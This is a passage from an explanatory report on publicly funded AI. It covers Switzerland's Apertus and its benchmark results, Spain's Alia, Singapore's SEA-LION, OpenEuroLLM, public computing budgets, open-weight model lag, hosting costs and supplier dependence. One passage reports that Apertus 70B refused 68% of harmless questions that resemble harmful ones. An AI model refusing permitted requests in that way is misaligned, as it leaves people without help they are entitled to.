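Apertus improved a great deal in ten months, but it still does worse on all six tests than Llama 3.3, a model of the same size that Meta released in December 2024. Llama even does better on questions about Switzerland. Apertus scores only 32% on the science test, where guessing among the four possible answers would score 25%. Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 do far better with fewer than half as many parameters, and neither is its company's strongest model.

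In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, the national AI programme, said that fully open models perform worse because they cannot use some data. Apertus uses only openly available data and leaves out websites that have opted out of AI crawling. That probably explains only part of the gap, because K2-V2, from a university that Abu Dhabi's government founded, also comes with its training data and beats Apertus on five of the six tests.

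Apertus does best in languages that companies neglect. Bilingual judges scored translations from German into Sursilvan, a form of Romansh, and gave the small Apertus 1.5 an average of 77 out of 100. EuroLLM, a larger European model, got 3.5, and a model of the same size from the French company Mistral got 0. The judges did not know which model had written each translation, but Xu and colleagues recruited them from their own team and professional contacts.

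The canton of Ticino has decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents, including the migration office's sensitive personal files, without relying on commercial providers. In Basel, the news outlet Bajour runs the model on its own computers to prepare local political news and search years of parliamentary transcripts, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Bajour's editor says the model's openness and transparency suit the newsroom.

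The total number of Apertus users is unclear. The model has passed four million downloads on Hugging Face, but one organisation can download a model many times without using it. Oleg Lavrovsky, who manages the project's community, told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 deployments and more than 100 adapted versions. Liip, a Zurich company that tested Apertus in a tool for answering residents' questions about the city, found version 1.5 better but has not used it for clients. Liip's main complaint is that Apertus's answers do not always stick to the documents it was given.

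On short factual questions, the 70-billion-parameter version gave false answers 60% of the time, up from 54% for version 1.0, a weakness that would matter in any public information service. It also became much more cautious. After the last stage of training, it refused 68% of a set of harmless questions chosen because they resemble harmful ones, although Xu and colleagues think refusal was reasonable for some of them.

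### Spain, Singapore and the European Union

Spain's Alia has 40 billion parameters. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public research centre, used government and EU money to train it on its MareNostrum 5 computer in 35 European languages, including Catalan, Basque and Galician. When Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez launched it in January 2025, the government planned two trials: an assistant for staff at the tax agency and a tool to help family doctors spot heart failure early. Alia is closer to the government than Apertus because a ministry pays for it and it is intended for state agencies.

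In December 2023 Singapore committed S$70 million (about US$53 million) to a national language model programme. AI Singapore trained the first versions of its SEA-LION model from scratch, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. It has since adapted larger models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, and more recently Apertus, to the languages of Southeast Asia. Teo told Swissinfo that AI Singapore chose Apertus because researchers can see exactly what data went into it. Adapting a foreign model lets a small country spend its money on language data and testing. AI Singapore also helped develop SEA-HELM, a set of tests covering Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese.

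Europe has had the opposite problem, with too many separate models. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent et al., 2026) lists French, Finnish, Swedish, Italian and Norwegian models trained mostly with public resources. These models served their languages, but splitting the available computing power among them left no team with enough to build a frontier model. Researchers started Sweden's GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish, a reason that weakens as commercial models learn more languages.

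OpenEuroLLM is the EU's attempt to combine these efforts. Its 20 institutions started in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, and they now have more than 10 million chip-hours on four European supercomputers, about as much as Apertus 1.5 received. They have published reference models, which other researchers use for comparison. Tan and colleagues support the project, and some of them work on it, but they call the models' quality "unremarkable" beside leading open-weight models.

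### Public computing centres and private spending

More public money has gone into computing power than into models. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers free access to computers, data and models. A federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation instead began a pilot in January 2024, using existing budgets and donations. Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits, and Nvidia promised $30 million in computing and software. The pilot has supported several hundred projects.

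New York's Empire AI started in 2024 with more than $400 million from the state, universities and private donors. It runs a shared computing centre at the University at Buffalo for researchers at its member universities. California's CalCompute is still only a plan. The state law SB 53 calls for a proposal by 1 January 2027, but only if the state budget funds the planning.

By October 2025, the EU had chosen 19 AI Factories, which give start-ups and small companies free computing time. The factories and the supercomputers behind them account for about €10 billion in EU and national spending between 2021 and 2027. The EU also wants to help fund several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, roughly half as many as xAI had at one site in 2024.

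Private companies plan to spend far more, with capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta set to total up to $740 billion in 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October. That is about $84 million an hour. The table shows how long the four companies would take to spend each public budget at that rate, with euros converted at about $1.15.

| Public programme | Budget | Time the four companies take to spend it |
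|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million | 30 minutes |
| Singapore's language model programme | S$70 million | 40 minutes |
| Empire AI, at launch | $400 million | 5 hours |
| NAIRR, as the task force proposed it | $2.6 billion over six years | 31 hours |
| EU supercomputers and AI Factories | €10 billion over seven years | 6 days |

The companies also build data centres for online shops, advertising and business customers, so not all of this money goes to AI. Even so, no public programme can match the largest companies at training frontier models.

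Public computers have been more successful when outside groups used them to build something that companies had not published. LAION, a non-profit, used public supercomputers in Germany and Italy to train models that connect pictures and sounds with text. Tan and colleagues report that LAION's sound model, CLAP, had 14 million downloads a month in January 2026, against 6 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. One of them works for LAION, but anyone can check download counts. CLAP is much smaller than a chatbot, which suggests that public computing time is most useful for specialised models.

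### How far open-weight models are behind

A government can offer everyone a good chatbot without training one, by downloading an open-weight model and running it on public or rented computers. How good the service is then depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A government using open-weight models would therefore offer its citizens a service nearly three months further behind if it ruled out Chinese ones.

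Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on an index that combines many tests. For cybersecurity, its researcher Barry found a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions are secret. Developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on questions that resemble the public ones. The private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle a new task, so three months is the optimistic end of the range.

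For everyday use, a lag of several months may not matter much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open and closed models can both handle tasks that would take a skilled person less than eight hours, and that closed models lead mainly on longer ones. Most questions about a tax form or a school essay would take far less time than that. But Apertus is much further behind than the models a government could download. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that uses Apertus, told Swissinfo that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

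### Training a public model or hosting someone else's

Hosting an existing model gives users a better model sooner than training one, and the host can switch whenever a stronger one appears. Many developers already work this way. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that Hugging Face users turn to a new model in large numbers and soon move on to the next. A public team that has spent a year training its own model has a strong reason to keep using it after better ones appear.

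But the host does not know what data the model was trained on and cannot make its developer release another. Tan and colleagues cite a report that Llama 4 will be Meta's last open-weight family. Copies that a government has already downloaded would keep working but slowly fall behind newer models. A political decision could also cut off the supply of new models. Mozilla reports that the US government considered a ban affecting open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it. Chinese models may also avoid subjects that China's government censors, so a public host would have to test for this and retrain the model if necessary.

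Training a model gives a public body control over the model's data and languages. It also keeps people in the public sector who know how models work and can judge what companies sell. The Apertus team believes research institutions need this expertise to teach the next generation of engineers.

Adapting an existing model, as SEA-LION does, provides much of the benefit of both for less money. It works best for languages that were in the original model's training data. A language with almost no text online needs new recordings and documents first, and a public body could pay for those whichever model it used. Mozilla mentions a broadcaster in northern New Zealand that builds speech models for Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them.

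### What free public access would cost

The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, offers free access to public models by pooling computing power donated from several countries. It is the official international provider of Apertus and offers a version that anyone can try without an account. No state owns the utility, and it depends on its donors, so it cannot guarantee service to everyone.

A national service would need a budget. Suppose that 50 million people each use 20,000 tokens a day, or roughly 15,000 words including the text the model reads:

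- 50 million × 20,000 = 1 trillion tokens a day
- 1 trillion × 365 = 365 trillion tokens a year
- at $1 per million tokens, that costs $365 million a year, or $7.30 a person

The result depends almost entirely on the price, and every extra dollar per million tokens adds $365 million a year. Companies charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads, so the calculation below assumes three tokens read for every one written. In late 2025, Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable public model, for an average of $10. DeepSeek charged $0.28 and $0.42 for its open-weight V3.2 model, for an average of about $0.32.

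The strongest open-weight models are no longer that cheap compared with the frontier. In September 2026, Mozilla found that open-weight models two or three points behind the leading closed models on a standard index cost 30% to 60% as much. Against the $10 price, that would be $3 to $6 for a strong open-weight model.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Cost per year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
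| DeepSeek V3.2, late 2025 | $0.32 | $115 million | $2.30 |
| Original assumption | $1 | $365 million | $7.30 |
| Strong open-weight model, at 30% of the frontier price | $3 | $1.1 billion | $22 |
| Strong open-weight model, at 60% of the frontier price | $6 | $2.2 billion | $44 |
| Frontier model | $10 | $3.65 billion | $73 |

A service could use a cheap model for most questions and an expensive one for the rest. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). If the service sent nine questions in ten to a model that costs $1 per million tokens and the rest to one that costs $10, the average would be $1.90 per million tokens, or about $690 million a year.

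These sums are large for a public service but possible. The $1.1 billion that Congress took back from American public broadcasting in 2025 would have paid for a year of the strong open-weight model at the lower price. The commercial price already covers the host's chips, electricity and profit, but a public service would also have to pay for user support and staff to help people who find the technology difficult.

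The industry has the capacity to run this service. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Fireworks, which hosts open models, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, 40 times what the service would need. Running it on public supercomputers would be harder. If each chip handled 3,000 tokens a second, the service would need about 3,900 chips on an average day and perhaps twice as many in busy hours. Meeting that peak would take up most of Alps, leaving little for science. According to EPFL, CSCS is launching its own service for Apertus 1.5, but only for the centre's existing users.

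The sum covers conversation but not agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks and reread their notes and files at every step. If each of the 50 million people had an agent that used a million tokens a day, the cost would be about $55 billion a year at $3 per million tokens. A public service would have to limit agents or charge for them. As companies sell more of their AI as agents, a public service that offered only conversation for free would provide a shrinking share of what paying customers get.

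### Whether governments can build fast enough

Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, thinks governments cannot hire the people they would need to build AI. In *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), he responds to a Vanderbilt paper proposing that the American government build its own AI, from chips to applications. According to the paper, a public workforce would be cheaper and mission-driven. Lockwood says no such workforce exists in AI, because anyone the government trains can earn more elsewhere. He thinks staff will keep leaving until public employers offer competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people.

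Lockwood also argues that the government already has a better model. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation have run national supercomputers for decades through contractors and technology companies. In his view, bringing that work inside the government would add rules and slow it down. He doubts that public AI would be free of conflicts of interest, given how American campaigns are financed.

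Tan and colleagues accept that public technology projects are often slow, badly run and open to capture, but note that public institutions also produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. They argue that government employees need not do all the work of public AI. Governments could fund non-profits, or set up a body that several countries own together, as European governments did with the physics laboratory CERN. They add that governments already spend a lot on AI from private companies and could attach public conditions to that money.

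Apertus supports parts of both arguments. A core team of 23 people, with several dozen other contributors, trained a large model and greatly improved it within a year, which shows that public institutions can hire enough skilled people to build large models. But the team works at universities, where researchers accept lower pay in return for freedom and the chance to publish, and a ministry would struggle to offer the same. Apertus is also well behind Meta's 2024 model. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says it is not meant to compete with private frontier models.

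Lockwood's objection is much weaker against hosting an open-weight model, which requires good engineers but not the few hundred people in the world who can train a frontier model. A government could also hire a company to host it. CERN and GPS are imperfect precedents too, because neither had rivals releasing something better every few months.

### Who can use public AI

Public AI has widened access mostly for researchers and for speakers of small languages. NAIRR, Empire AI and the AI Factories serve universities, start-ups and small companies, but they give nothing directly to a family or a village school. The public models are free to download, but running the large ones takes a powerful computer. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, also notes that an open licence does not help people who lack the computers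 and expertise to use the model. No AI system has yet qualified under the international standard for digital public goods.

Commercial chatbots reach far more people than publicly owned ones, and many people use them for free. Tan and colleagues argue that this access is fragile because a company can withdraw it, as Alibaba did in April 2026 when it ended free use of its Qwen Code tool. Access to publicly owned AI is also fragile while it depends on donated computers and short-term grants.

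The language results are stronger. Apertus's training text covers more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English, but the model does not handle every language well. Human judges gave its translations into the dialects of Bern and St Gallen only 34 and 28 out of 100, although both rival models scored even lower. Improving results in these languages will probably require more people to write and record material in them.

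### What outsiders can check

Public models are far more open to inspection than commercial ones. The Apertus team publishes the model's weights, data, training code and intermediate versions, along with the charter that guides its behaviour. Researchers used the intermediate versions to study when particular faults appear during training, which outsiders cannot do with a closed model. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gave the summary document 87 out of 100 for transparency and 84 for usefulness, but only 48 for how clearly it presents general information.

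The openness also made weaknesses public. Xu and colleagues reported that the 70-billion-parameter version makes up more answers than the model it replaced, and that they had dropped one of its training stages because of a mistake in their settings. A company selling a model would have little reason to publish either fact.

People can see much more of Apertus than they can change. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509* page explains how anyone can ask the team to remove personal data or copyrighted text. Researchers at the institutes decide what the charter contains and which languages to add next. Swiss residents can criticise those choices, but they have no equivalent of an American electricity hearing. How much computing time Apertus gets is also a public decision, and Lavrovsky acknowledged to Swissinfo that people disagree about it.

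### Dependence on private suppliers

Every large public model depends on private companies for hardware. Alps, MareNostrum 5 and Germany's Jupiter supercomputer all use Nvidia chips, and Finland's Lumi uses chips from AMD, another American company. An American export ban could therefore stop a European public model as easily as the June 2026 order stopped Anthropic's, even if the data centre is publicly owned.

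The teams also rely on private models. Xu and colleagues trained the small Apertus 1.5, a Swiss public model, to follow its charter of Swiss values. They used Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to judge and comment on its answers. When Apertus judged itself instead, its answers fitted the charter better, winning 73% of comparisons against 67% with Qwen, but it did worse at mathematics, so the team chose Qwen. The team disclosed this, and nothing suggests that Qwen slanted the answers, but the choice shows how a public developer can depend on a company without buying anything from it.

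Donations create another kind of dependence. Researchers who use NAIRR's free cloud credits learn the donors' tools and may keep paying for them after the credits run out. That gives companies a commercial reason to donate, but no published evidence shows that a donor influenced which projects the programme approved.

There is also no known case of a politician changing a public model's answers, but this is only weak reassurance because few people use these models and a minister would gain little by slanting them. Politicians would have more reason to interfere with Alia if Spain's ministries came to depend on it, since the government would both pay for the model and be its largest user. Researchers could use the published weights to compare one version with the next, but only if Spain kept publishing them.
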